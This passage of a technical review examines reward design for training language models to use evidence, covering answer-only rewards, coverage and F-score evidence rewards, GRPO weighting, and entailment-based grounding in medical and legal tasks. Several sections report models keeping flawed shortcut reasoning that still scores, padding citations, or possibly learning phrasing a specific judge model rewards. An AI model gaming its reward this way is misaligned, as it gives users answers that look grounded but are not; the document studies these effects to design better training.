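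A third experiment shows that a poorly chosen intermediate reward can make a model much less accurate. The standard way to solve the scheduling puzzle begins by sorting the activities by finishing time, so Alam and Rastogi rewarded only a correctly sorted list. Accuracy fell to almost zero because the model gave the sorted list as its answer. The model recovered when they switched back to rewarding the count after 10 updates, but when they switched after 30, it could no longer improve even on its training puzzles. Combining the sorting reward with rewards for the count and the rows avoided the collapse but improved neither the sorting nor the answers. The models rewarded for rows wrote an exactly correct sorted list only about 2% of the time, yet found the right schedule far more often, so a model's answer does not necessarily depend on a step that a textbook recommends.

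### When correct answers do reward good reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a result that favours the answer-only reward. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and c the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. The average reward is then μ = cα + (1 − c)β. With large groups in which the rewards vary, the average advantages under GRPO are

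correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training favours correct reasoning without anyone checking it. For example, let 30% of rollouts reason correctly and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 40% of the time. Correct reasoning then has an average advantage of +0.70 and flawed reasoning one of −0.30.

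The condition seems reasonable for difficult mathematics, where few wrong derivations end in the right number. Wen and colleagues compared a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters before and after answer-only training. Given enough attempts, the untrained model gave a correct answer at least once on as many problems as the trained model. But when a judge model also had to approve the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a US competition exam, for any number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which contained many physics problems.

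If a shortcut succeeds more often than sound reasoning does, the signs in the theorem flip, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, raising the success rate of flawed reasoning from 40% to 95% makes the average advantage −0.14 for correct reasoning and +0.06 for flawed reasoning. This could happen with documents if a model gets confused more often when it reads every relevant passage than when it copies the most prominent one.

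Shortcuts can also survive when the condition holds, because β is an average over every kind of flawed reasoning. Suppose the flawed 70% of rollouts are of two kinds. A shortcut, used in 20% of all rollouts, gives the correct answer 90% of the time, and other flawed reasoning, used in 50%, does so 20% of the time. The average β is still 40%, so the theorem still applies, but the shortcut has the same advantage as correct reasoning, +0.70. As training removes the other flawed reasoning, β rises towards 90% and the pressure to reason correctly disappears, with the shortcut still in use. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but their results on easy questions look more like this example. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of those questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of the correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

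The same analysis applies to evidence if "correct reasoning" means using all the relevant passages. When a model answers correctly just as often using only some of those passages, α equals β, and the theorem doesn't show that rewarding correct answers encourages the model to use them all.

### How the starting model and the questions matter

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, make the condition more precise by applying it to each step. In their simplified model of training, a step becomes more likely exactly when the model is more likely to succeed with that step than without it. Whether a step becomes more likely can therefore depend on what the model usually does next.

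In a two-step example, the model sees a 1 or a 2, each half the time, and then writes two digits. Writing 1, 1 is always correct, writing 2, 2 is correct only if the model saw a 1, and mixed pairs are always wrong. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability 0.2 at each step. If it starts with 1, it must write another 1 to succeed, which happens 20% of the time. If it starts with 2, it writes another 2 80% of the time, and half of those answers are correct, so it succeeds 40% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the model towards 2, 2, and accuracy ends at 50%. If the model writes 1 more than a third of the time before training, it learns to write 1, 1 instead and reaches full accuracy.

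In this analysis, the model trains only on correct rollouts, sampling until it finds one. For the passages above, that would take 125 attempts on average with three essential passages and 3,125 with five. The update would be in the right direction, but the number of attempts needed to find a success would grow just as Chen and colleagues describe.

Including easier questions in training can help. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that rewarding only the final answer can teach a one-layer model to follow a chain of links if enough training examples start near the end of the chain. Without such examples, the model stays close to its starting point for a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. They then trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve systems of equations and tested it on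 the hardest level, level 15.

| Levels in training | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on very simple problems also failed. The equivalent for evidence is to mix questions that need one or two passages with questions that need five. In the earlier example, a one-passage question has a gradient of 0.16. If training on these questions raises the model's chance of selecting a relevant passage from 0.2 to 0.5, and the skill carries over, the gradient on five-passage questions grows about sixtyfold, from 0.000256 to 0.0156.

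Researchers can also write questions so that shortcuts fail. In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hide the real question in a long set of documents. The model starts from a random 32-character key, finds the entry that gives the next key, and continues until it reaches the question, which it must answer from the same documents. Other chains of keys lead to decoy questions. Every link is necessary because the model can't guess a key or remember one from earlier training.

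The training rewarded only the answer. Across five benchmarks of questions about documents, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 48.9 before training, 66.2 after training on ordinary questions, and 72.4 when the training set included hidden questions. Changing the training questions can therefore produce large gains without a reward for using evidence. The model first needed training on easier data, which is consistent with Ran-Milo and colleagues' result. The benchmarks score only answers, so they don't measure how much of the evidence the model used.

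Experiments on models that search for documents also support the simple reward. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) added a reward for retrieving text that contains the answer and found no benefit. It attributes this to the fact that a successful search already makes a correct answer much more likely, which means D is large. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares Search-R1, which rewards matching answers, with IGPO, which also rewards individual search steps. With an eight-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 averaged 49.5% and IGPO 49.1% under one prompt format, while Search-R1 averaged 42.4% and IGPO 42.9% under another. With a seven-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 scored higher under both formats.

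Neither kind of reward helps much when a model almost never succeeds. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates gains from finishing in time, answering more reliably and solving new problems, and finds that answer-only training rarely produces gains of the third kind. Yu and colleagues found that their rewards for reasoning also didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the starting model scored near zero, because such rewards add no information about how to solve the task. An evidence reward with a reference list adds information about where to look, but not about what to conclude.

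### Signs that an answer-only reward will do

A developer can check most of the conditions with the starting model and a short training run.

- Most questions produce both correct and incorrect answers when the model tries them eight or sixteen times. If nearly every group fails, easier questions are the first thing to add.
- Among rollouts for the same question, those that use more of the relevant evidence are correct more often. This is a rough estimate of D. Comparing rollouts across different questions would mislead, because easy questions may have both better coverage and better answers.
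- The model fails without the documents, and it also fails when any one necessary fact is missing from all of them. Otherwise memory or a single passage may be enough.
- The answer is hard to guess. A name or an exact amount is safer than a yes or no.
- The starting model already bases its answers on what it writes. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tasks on which the reasoning mattered before training tended to be those on which it mattered afterwards.
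- During a short answer-only run, coverage keeps rising along with accuracy. If accuracy rises while coverage stays flat, the model has probably found a way to answer without the remaining evidence.

All these signs concern the answer. A doctor checking a diagnosis or a lawyer defending an opinion also needs the findings or authorities behind it, including those that were not necessary to reach it. They also need evidence that should make the model more or less confident without changing its conclusion. A reward based only on the answer gives no credit for either kind of evidence, however good the questions and the starting model are.

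## Rewarding the model for finding all the relevant evidence

The most direct way to reward a model for finding evidence is to compare the passages it selects with a list of the relevant ones. The model earns credit for each relevant passage it selects, even if it could have answered without that passage. The list must be complete and accurate, because the model will learn to repeat any omissions or mistakes in it.

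### Where the list comes from

Labels showing which evidence is relevant have traditionally come from human annotators. For HotpotQA, a widely used set of questions that each need two Wikipedia articles, crowdworkers wrote questions about chains of documents and marked the paragraphs that support each answer. Repeating this work for every new kind of document is expensive.

A cheaper method is to choose the passages first and then write a question that needs them. Chen and colleagues split about 51,000 books, scientific papers and code repositories, each 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long, into 64 chunks apiece. A program grouped chunks with similar content. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, then wrote three questions with answers for each of four groups per document and listed the chunks each answer needs. The same model rated every question from 1 to 10 for clarity, correctness and the relevance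 of its evidence. The researchers kept the best question for each document only if it was rated at least 9, which left 46,000 questions.

To test how much the ratings matter, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on the best-rated, median-rated and worst-rated questions. It scored 38.6, 36.6 and 34.8 on LongBench v2, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Even training on the worst-rated set beat answer-only training on the best-rated set, which scored 32.4. The ratings cover the question and answer as well as the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 3.8-point gap between the best-rated and worst-rated sets comes from errors in the evidence lists.

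The difficulty of the training questions mattered about as much. The score of 38.6 came from training without the questions the model could already answer well. The score was 35.6 with those questions left in, and 35.8 when the researchers removed the hard questions instead.

In this pipeline, the model that writes a question sees only one group of chunks, so it can't list relevant chunks from other groups. If a model in training cites one of those chunks, the reward treats the citation as an error. Duplicates make this worse, because a model that cites an unlisted copy of a fact misses the listed passage and also loses precision.

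Questions can also be built from links between documents. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, follow hyperlinks from one Wikipedia article to the next and have a small model write a question by working backwards along the chain. For example, the article on the novel *Then We Came to the End* links to its publisher, Little, Brown and Company, which was founded in 1837. Replacing the publisher's name with a description gives a question that needs both articles: in what year was the publisher of *Then We Came to the End* founded?

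Han and colleagues keep a question only if its answer is correct, the answer can't be produced without the documents, and no smaller part of the chain is enough to answer it. They also discard questions for which a simple keyword search returns documents from the chain among its top 20 results. They trained four models on 4,000 of these questions and, separately, on 5,276 HotpotQA questions with human annotations. The average scores differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, and each source was ahead for two of the models. For questions about linked articles, constructed lists therefore seem to work about as well as human ones. But they still have the problem with duplicates, because a different article that also gives the founding year earns no reward.

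*RecaLLM* (2026) rewards a model for quoting passages that overlap with a list of the relevant evidence. For questions about long documents that have no such list, *RecaLLM* gives full marks for quoting any passage, which encourages the model to quote but can't teach it which passages matter.

### What coverage, F1 and F2 pay for

With a list in hand, the next choice is whether to score a selection by coverage alone or by an F-score. In an F-score, a number β sets how much coverage counts relative to precision:

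F = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

F1 sets β to 1 and weights precision and recall equally, while F2 sets β to 2 and favours recall. The table compares the two scores for a document with 64 chunks, four of which are relevant.

| Chunks selected | Coverage | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 relevant, none irrelevant | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 relevant, none irrelevant | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
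| 4 relevant, 4 irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| All 64 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The last two rows have the same coverage score. F1 gives the same score to a response that misses half the evidence and to one that finds all of it along with an equal amount of irrelevant text. F2 scores the second response clearly higher, which suits a task where a missing finding does more harm than an unnecessary citation.

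The measures also differ in how sure the model should be before it adds a chunk. The same formula can be written with counts:

F = (1 + β²) × relevant chunks selected / (chunks selected + β² × all relevant chunks)

Adding a chunk always raises the denominator by one, but it raises the numerator only if the chunk is relevant, so it improves the expected score when the chunk's chance of being relevant is greater than F / (1 + β²). For a model that has found two relevant chunks and nothing else, this threshold is 33% under F1 and 11% under F2. With three found, it rises to 43% and 16%. Coverage has no threshold, so adding a chunk with any chance of being relevant improves the expected score. A chunk picked at random from the remaining 62 has a 3% chance of being one of the two missing ones, which is below the threshold for either F-score.

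A model that has found nothing relevant has an F-score of zero, so further wrong guesses can't lower it. This is useful early in training, when the model still needs to explore.

The F-scores are accurate only if the list is complete and contains nothing unnecessary. If chunk 3 is unnecessary in the Mehrikan example, a response that cites only the other three chunks still gets the second row's scores, and training will push the model to cite chunk 3 as well.

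### Paying in full only for correct answers

A model rewarded only for its selection can become good at selecting without getting better at answering, as Chen and colleagues found. Their full reward therefore depends on both. Let A be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

reward = A + η × F2 + (1 − η) × A × F2

The model always receives a share η of its F-score and gets the rest only if the answer is correct. With η at 0.1, the paper's setting, a correct answer earns 1 + F2 and a wrong answer earns 0.1 × F2. In the example with four relevant and four irrelevant chunks, the reward is 1.83 with a correct answer and 0.08 with a wrong one. A wrong answer always earns less than a correct one, regardless of which chunks the model selects.

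They compared this with answer-only training on the same questions.

| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
| | Answer-only | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| | With evidence reward | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | None | 65.0 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| | Answer-only | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
| | With evidence reward | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
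| Qwen, 14 billion | None | 75.20 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
| | Answer-only | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| | With evidence reward | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

RULER-QA and LongReason are artificial tests in which the model has to combine facts from long inputs. The evidence reward produced the highest scores on every benchmark with every model. On RULER-QA, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.90 with the evidence reward and 73.17 with answer-only training. Answer-only training slightly lowered this model's scores, so the evidence reward's gain over the untrained model was smaller, at 13.7 points. The reward helped most on the longest inputs. For the same model, its advantage over answer-only training was 9 points at 32,000 tokens and 19 points at 128,000, which is twice the length of the longest training document.

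On LongBench v2, an η of 0.1 worked better than 0 or 1. A β of 2 worked best. With lower values the model selected too few chunks, and with higher values it selected too much irrelevant text. Splitting the test documents into anywhere from 16 to 128 chunks made little difference, even though all the training documents had 64.

Other experiments suggest that the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up. Gao and Marttinen added an F1 reward for the selected evidence to answer-only training, as a baseline for their own method. On LongBench v2, this raised the scores of three models by only 1.0 to 1.3 points, compared with 3.8 to 6.7 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Both groups trained the same Llama model, which gained 1.0 points in Gao and Marttinen's experiments and 3.8 in Chen and colleagues'. Gao and Marttinen used F1 instead of F2, 9,000 questions instead of 46,000, and a different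 mix of data. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences.

*CoEM* (2026) gives a better-controlled comparison for a model that reads 800 documents in chunks and decides what to keep in a memory. Adding an evidence reward changes the relative weight of the answer reward, so the baseline uses the same answer weight. Across three random seeds, evidence feedback raised the answer F1 score over this baseline by 4.5 points on HotpotQA and 5.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set of questions. The baseline's standard deviations across seeds were below one point. About half the gain appeared only when each decision to keep or discard something was also rewarded according to its later consequences.

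### Why search agents may need coverage alone

Han and colleagues reward plain coverage in DAVID-GRPO, their method for training small models to search Wikipedia. The reward gives equal weight to a correct answer and to the share of the listed documents that appeared in any of the model's search results.

Rewarding coverage alone makes more sense for search than for selecting chunks of a novel. A model that lists chunk numbers chooses every number it lists, but a search engine returns several documents at a time, and the model can't exclude the irrelevant ones. Rewarding precision would penalize the model for irrelevant documents that the search engine returned.

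Suppose a question needs two documents and each search returns three. The first search finds one of the two, for an F1 of 0.40. If a second search finds the other, F1 rises to 0.50, but if the second search returns three irrelevant documents, F1 falls to 0.25. A second search therefore raises expected F1 only if its chance of success is above 60%. With F2 as the reward, the threshold is 27%. With coverage, there is no such threshold because a failed search doesn't lower the reward.

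Han and colleagues tested F1 and coverage when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often the model's answers exactly matched the reference, averaged over six question sets, and its searches on HotpotQA.

| Reward | Exact answers | Searches per question | Questions with both documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 16.5% | 2.52 | 18.5% |
| Plus coverage | 20.0% | 2.60 | 27.4% |
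| Plus coverage, with continuation | 22.0% | 3.05 | 31.6% |
| F1 in place of coverage | 14.8% | 1.23 | 15.1% |

Continuation adds a step to the sampling. If no rollout in a group earns the full reward, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring rollout, cuts it off after the last search that found something new, and samples new endings from there.

The model trained with F1 had the highest precision but usually stopped after one search. It did worse than the model with no evidence reward, so a badly chosen measure can be worse than leaving evidence out of the reward. Repeating the training with three different sets of starting examples gave a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the drop from 22.0% to 14.8% is unlikely to be due to chance.

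The evidence that coverage works better than simpler retrieval rewards is weaker. Rewarding the model only for finding the document that contains the answer gave a score of 19.0%, one percentage point below coverage without continuation. The score also depended on the weight given to coverage, falling from 22.0% at a weight of 0.5 to 19.6% at 0.25 and 20.3% at 0.75.

These results come from training with very few rollouts, 144 per update on four consumer graphics cards. Small models trained this way often learn to answer from memory and stop searching. Han and colleagues start by mixing four worked examples from a larger model with the small model's own rollouts. Without these examples, the small model never answered a question correctly. Rewarding coverage may matter less with more rollouts, because more of them will find the evidence by chance.

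The number of searches also needs a limit. DAVID-GRPO allows five. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trains a model to use chemistry tools. Rewarding coverage alone led to 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and adding precision to the reward fixed this. Because the model chose every call itself, the penalty for unnecessary calls applied to the decisions that caused them.

A reward can also score the search and the final selection separately. The reward in *Harness-1* (2026) includes an F2 score and a separate coverage score for every document the model came across. A model can then search widely without a penalty for each irrelevant result, but still has a reason to leave those results out of its final set.

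### Rewarding changes in the evidence gathered

The rewards described so far score a finished collection, so they give no direct credit for finding a missing document or discarding a misleading one. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) partly addresses this by scoring each search individually. A search earns credit only for listed evidence that earlier searches missed, and recovering part of the remaining evidence earns more when the model has already found much of the list.

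MAVEN, Gao and Marttinen's method for adding, dropping and linking evidence, doesn't use a list of relevant passages in its reward. The second, frozen model that scores each change has four billion parameters and reads only the question and the evidence collected so far. Its loss measures how surprising it finds the correct answer. The value of a collection E is the proportion of that surprise that the evidence removes:

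value(E) = (loss without evidence − loss with E) / loss without evidence

In the bridge question, suppose one report gives the day the bridge reopened and another gives the month. If the loss is 2.0 without evidence, 1.9 with either report alone, and 0.4 with both, then the value is 0.05 for either report alone and 0.80 for both together.

If the reward for adding a report were only the immediate rise in value, the first report would earn 0.05 and the second 0.75, although the answer needs both equally. MAVEN therefore adds a term, calculated at the end of the rollout, that measures how much the final value would fall without the report. This is the leave-one-out score from the tests of dependence, applied to the second model.

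add reward = 0.6 × immediate gain + 0.4 × loss of final value if removed

The immediate gain can't count for more than 0.3. The first report earns 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33, and the second earns 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.48. Both now receive substantial credit. The model can earn a further reward for explaining how the two fit together, equal to the value that the reports have only in combination:

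link reward = value(both) − value(first) − value(second) = 0.80 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.70

The result differs if each report gives the full date. Suppose the value is 0.80 with either report and still 0.80 with both. The first report then earns 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and neither the second report nor linking the two earns anything. MAVEN rewards evidence that is sufficient for the answer, whereas scoring against a complete reference list also rewards a second source that confirms it.

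MAVEN has a more serious limitation when the relevant evidence conflicts. A relevant passage that makes the correct answer less likely lowers the value, so the model loses reward for adding it and gains reward for dropping it. A model meant to show a doctor the findings for and against a diagnosis would need to be trained with a different reward.

The method performed well on the questions it was designed for. These scores are for LongBench v2.

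| Training | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 32.0 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| Answer plus F1 for evidence | 33.0 | 40.1 | 44.6 |
| MAVEN | 36.6 | 43.5 | 48.8 |

A version of the F1 baseline that could also add, drop and link evidence, but earned no reward for doing so, did barely better than the ordinary one, so having these actions available doesn't explain MAVEN's lead. Calculating the action rewards only from the final collection also gave substantially lower scores, which suggests the model benefits from feedback on each change. The model kept the most distractors when it was trained without the reward for dropping evidence.

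The training data favoured questions that need several chunks. Gao and Marttinen took a third of their questions from Chen and colleagues' dataset, and removed any where a single chunk provided more than 80% of the value of the full list. This check would also be useful with other rewards, because it catches questions that appear to need four chunks but need only one. Replacing the frozen model with a larger one from an earlier Qwen generation barely changed the scores.

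An F2 reward needs a trustworthy list and fits a model that chooses each passage itself. Coverage fits a model that has to keep searching and can't control what each search returns. MAVEN can work without a list, but it needs a known answer and gives little credit for evidence that doesn't help predict that answer.

### When the weight of the evidence reward cancels out

Most of these methods combine an evidence score with an answer score, and developers usually set the balance with a weight. As with the bonus for the Mehrikan question, GRPO cancels that weight when every answer in a group is correct, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

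Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus w times coverage, and four rollouts all answer correctly, with coverage of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75.

| w | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25, 1.5, 1.5, 1.75 | 0.177 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.025, 1.05, 1.05, 1.075 | 0.0177 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.0025, 1.005, 1.005, 1.0075 | 0.00177 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

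The weight does affect the advantages when some answers are wrong. Suppose the rollouts with coverage of 0.25 and 0.75 are correct and the two with 0.5 are wrong. If w is 1, the correct rollouts have advantages of +0.47 and +1.41. If w is 0.01, both have an advantage of about +1, so coverage hardly matters.

A small weight therefore keeps coverage secondary only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. As the model improves and more groups become entirely correct, coverage gains influence even though the weight stays the same. This can be useful, since the model learns nothing from an answer-only reward in such groups. But it also magnifies trivial differences in coverage. If three rollouts have coverage of 0.50 and the fourth has 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73.

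*When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu et al., 2026) proves a version of this for models that zoom in on parts of an image. The reward includes a small penalty for each unhelpful zoom. If every rollout is correct and none contains a helpful zoom, the advantages depend on the number of zooms but not on the size of the penalty. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) reports the same effect for a bonus based on the model's confidence. The bonus could add or subtract at most 0.05, compared with answer rewards of +1 and −1, but its weight approximately cancelled out whenever all the answers in a group agreed.

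The cancellation also helps explain Chen and colleagues' results for η. If every answer in a group is correct, each reward is 1 + F2 for any value of η. If every answer is wrong, each reward is η × F2, and η cancels as long as it is above zero. Raising η from 0 to 0.1 therefore provides the full signal in groups where every answer is wrong, and raising it further doesn't change the signal in those groups.

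When a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts, a large η can reward wrong answers. For example, suppose a group has one correct rollout with an F2 of 0.25 and three wrong ones with F2 scores of 1, 0.56 and 0. With η at 1, the wrong rollout with perfect evidence gets an advantage of +0.63. With η at 0.1, its advantage is −0.48, and only the correct rollout has a positive advantage. A small positive η thus lets the model learn from its failures without encouraging wrong answers when the group also has a correct one.

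There are two main repairs. The first is to divide each reward by its own spread within the group before weighting the rewards and adding them up. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this, then rescales the totals across the whole batch. MAVEN does something similar, with separate calculations for adding, dropping, linking and answering. The second repair, from Peng and colleagues, is to divide only the answer reward by its spread. They subtract the group's average from the other reward and leave the differences at their original size.

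When the weight is 0.1 and all answers are correct, the rollout with the best coverage gets the following advantage, before any rescaling across the batch.

| Method | Coverage 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 | Coverage 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Divide each reward by its own spread, then weight | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Subtract the average of the coverage reward only | +0.025 | +0.00075 |

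Both repairs make the weight matter, but only the last method also prevents trivial differences in coverage from having a large effect. With that method, however, a small weight may leave too little signal to learn from when every answer in a group is correct.

Removing the division from GRPO is simpler, but it worked less well in Liu and colleagues' experiments on tool use, where the model learned to make correct calls but not to follow the required format. They also found that weighting the rewards may fail even after the repair if one reward is much easier to earn than another, because the model concentrates on the easy one. In that case, they recommend giving the easy reward only when the model has earned the hard one.

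For evidence, that would mean rewarding coverage only when the answer is correct. The model would then learn nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong, although these are the groups where it most needs help finding the evidence. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a small reward for coverage whether or not the answer is correct.

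## Rewarding statements that the evidence supports

A coverage reward checks which passages a model picks out, but not what the model says about them. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that retrieves the right guideline and recommends the right heart drug, but writes that the drug cut cardiac events by 38% when the reduction in the trial was 14%. The assistant would receive full coverage and answer rewards, although a doctor who believed the figure might monitor the patient less closely. To catch the error, a scorer has to compare the statement with its source.

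Many rewards use an entailment model, usually a small one, to check whether the evidence supports a statement. The model takes two texts and estimates how likely the first is to imply the second, contradict it, or do neither.

### How EvidenceRL scores an explanation

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) train models on two tasks. In the medical task, the model reads an intensive care patient's record and writes five ranked heart diagnoses, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. In the legal task, it answers a multiple-choice question from the US bar exam and explains its choice.

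The medical reward scores the reasoning for the top three diagnoses in four steps.

1. A program builds one source text for each section of the record, such as the physical exam, the imaging reports or the ECG. Every source text also includes the patient's main complaint and the history of the illness. If the model received passages from a medical library, each passage gets its own source text too.
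2. For each source text, the entailment model calculates support = P(source implies reasoning) − P(source contradicts reasoning), which runs from −1 to +1.
3. The program keeps the score furthest from zero, with its sign.
4. It averages these scores over the three diagnoses and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the paragraph on heart failure scores +0.6 against the physical exam, +0.9 against the imaging and 0 against the ECG. Its overall score is then +0.9. If it scored −0.95 against the ECG instead, its overall score would be −0.95. Testing against one section at a time keeps each text short. A whole record could exceed the entailment model's input limit or make the relevant finding harder to detect.

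The medical reward tests each paragraph as a whole. Only the legal reward splits the reasoning into sentences. It tests each sentence against the one legal passage the dataset lists as the authority for the answer, then averages the scores.

The total reward is

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

where format is 1 for a response with the required structure, and grounding is the rescaled support score. In the medical task, correctness is the share of the top three diagnoses that match the reference list. Three wrong diagnoses with fully supported reasoning earn 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Three correct diagnoses with reasoning that the record neither supports nor contradicts earn 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the reward treats the two responses as equally good.

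### Medical and legal results

Tamo and colleagues trained on 3,700 patients and tested on 1,000 others. They also trained three models without the grounding term, so its effect can be separated from that of the correctness reward. F1 here compares the top three diagnoses with the reference list, and support is the average score across all source texts, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Reward | F1 | Support |
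|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | No training | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| | Format and correctness | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| | With grounding | 54.5 | 77.0 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | No training | 44.2 | 34.3 |
| | Format and correctness | 49.7 | 39.4 |
| | With grounding | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | No training | 46.5 | 21.5 |
| | Format and correctness | 54.2 | 25.8 |
| | With grounding | 49.3 | 38.0 |

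The grounding term raised support by 12 to 21 points and lowered F1 by 3 to 5. Models trained with the full reward still scored higher than the untrained models on both measures, but the gain in F1 came from the correctness reward.

For the Llama model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% before training to 61.6% with the full reward. The share that were wrong and contradicted by the record fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. Part of this improvement may be specific to the entailment model used in training. Across five models, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 5 to 30 points when measured with that entailment model, but by only 1 to 16 points when measured with an independent one. Tamo and colleagues attribute the difference to the independent model's lack of medical training. The trained models may also have learned phrasing that the first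 entailment model scores highly.

In the legal task, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave correct and supported answers to 41.0% of questions after training, up from 18.8%. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, a gain well within the margin of error of about nine points. For the other three models, a much larger share of correct answers also had support after training, while any gains in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

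### Why one source can score as well as five

The medical reward keeps only the strongest score, so the number of sources supporting a paragraph doesn't affect the reward. The table shows three cases with five sources.

| Support from each source | Strongest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.9 | +0.18 |
| +0.9, +0.9, +0.9, +0.9, +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| +0.9, −0.8, 0, 0, 0 | +0.9 | +0.02 |

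The third row is the most worrying, since a strong contradiction is ignored whenever the support is slightly stronger. There is still good reason to keep the strongest score, because averaging would penalize a true statement about an ECG for getting no support from a physical exam. Averaging would also favour vague statements, such as "the patient has a heart condition", that almost every section implies.

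The reward would need three changes to encourage the model to use more of the relevant evidence. The first is to score each statement separately. If a paragraph combines an ECG finding with an imaging finding, neither section alone implies the whole paragraph. Testing whole paragraphs against single sections can therefore discourage the model from combining evidence.

The second change is to remove the shared history from the source texts, or to subtract the support it provides on its own. For the trained Llama model, the average score across source texts was 77.0 and the strongest was 78.7. An ECG and a physical exam would rarely support the same paragraph almost equally, so most of the support probably comes from the history that every source text contains. A reward that counted supporting sections would then count the same history several times.

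The third change is to add a score that starts from the sources:

support = average, over statements, of the best support from any source

breadth = average, over relevant sources, of the best support that the source gives to any statement

When five sections are relevant, a response whose five statements all restate the imaging report has a support of 1 but a breadth of 1/5. If each statement instead reports a finding from a different relevant section, both are 1. Breadth is a form of coverage that also depends on what the model wrote, and like coverage it needs a list of relevant sources. It gives no extra credit when several sources support one statement, because whether agreement deserves credit depends on whether the sources are independent.

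### Unsupported claims and copied ones

MedAgent-R1 handles the trade-off between correctness and support differently. Its model searches medical sources and writes a list of claims with citations before it answers. The entailment model tests each claim against its cited sources, and again only the best score counts. If any claim scores 0.7 or less, or has no citation, the response gets no credit for a correct answer and is also penalized.

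Chen, Zhang and Cai started from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on worked examples. In the table, "unsupported claims" includes claims without a citation. The evidence score is an F1 score measured against the claims that physicians listed for each question.

| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
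| Then answer-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Then full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| Full reward, but correct answers always earn credit | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |

Answer-only training nearly doubled MedAgent-R1's rate of unsupported claims, whereas in EvidenceRL rewarding format and correctness slightly improved support. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can answer many exam questions from memory but needs the record to diagnose a particular patient. *GRACE*, a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning that shares its name with the reward described earlier, reports a decline like MedAgent-R1's. Rewarding only task performance improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6.

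Withholding credit did not reduce accuracy, and the evidence score rose even though the reward has no term for breadth. That score combines precision and coverage, so some of the rise may come from fewer bad claims. A drawback of the strict rule is that the model can lose all credit for a correct answer because of one doubtful claim, so it is safer to leave the claim out.

The fully trained model also depended more on what it retrieved. When the researchers replaced the search results with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by 17 points, compared with 5 points for the answer-only model. Some rewards use altered evidence like this during training.

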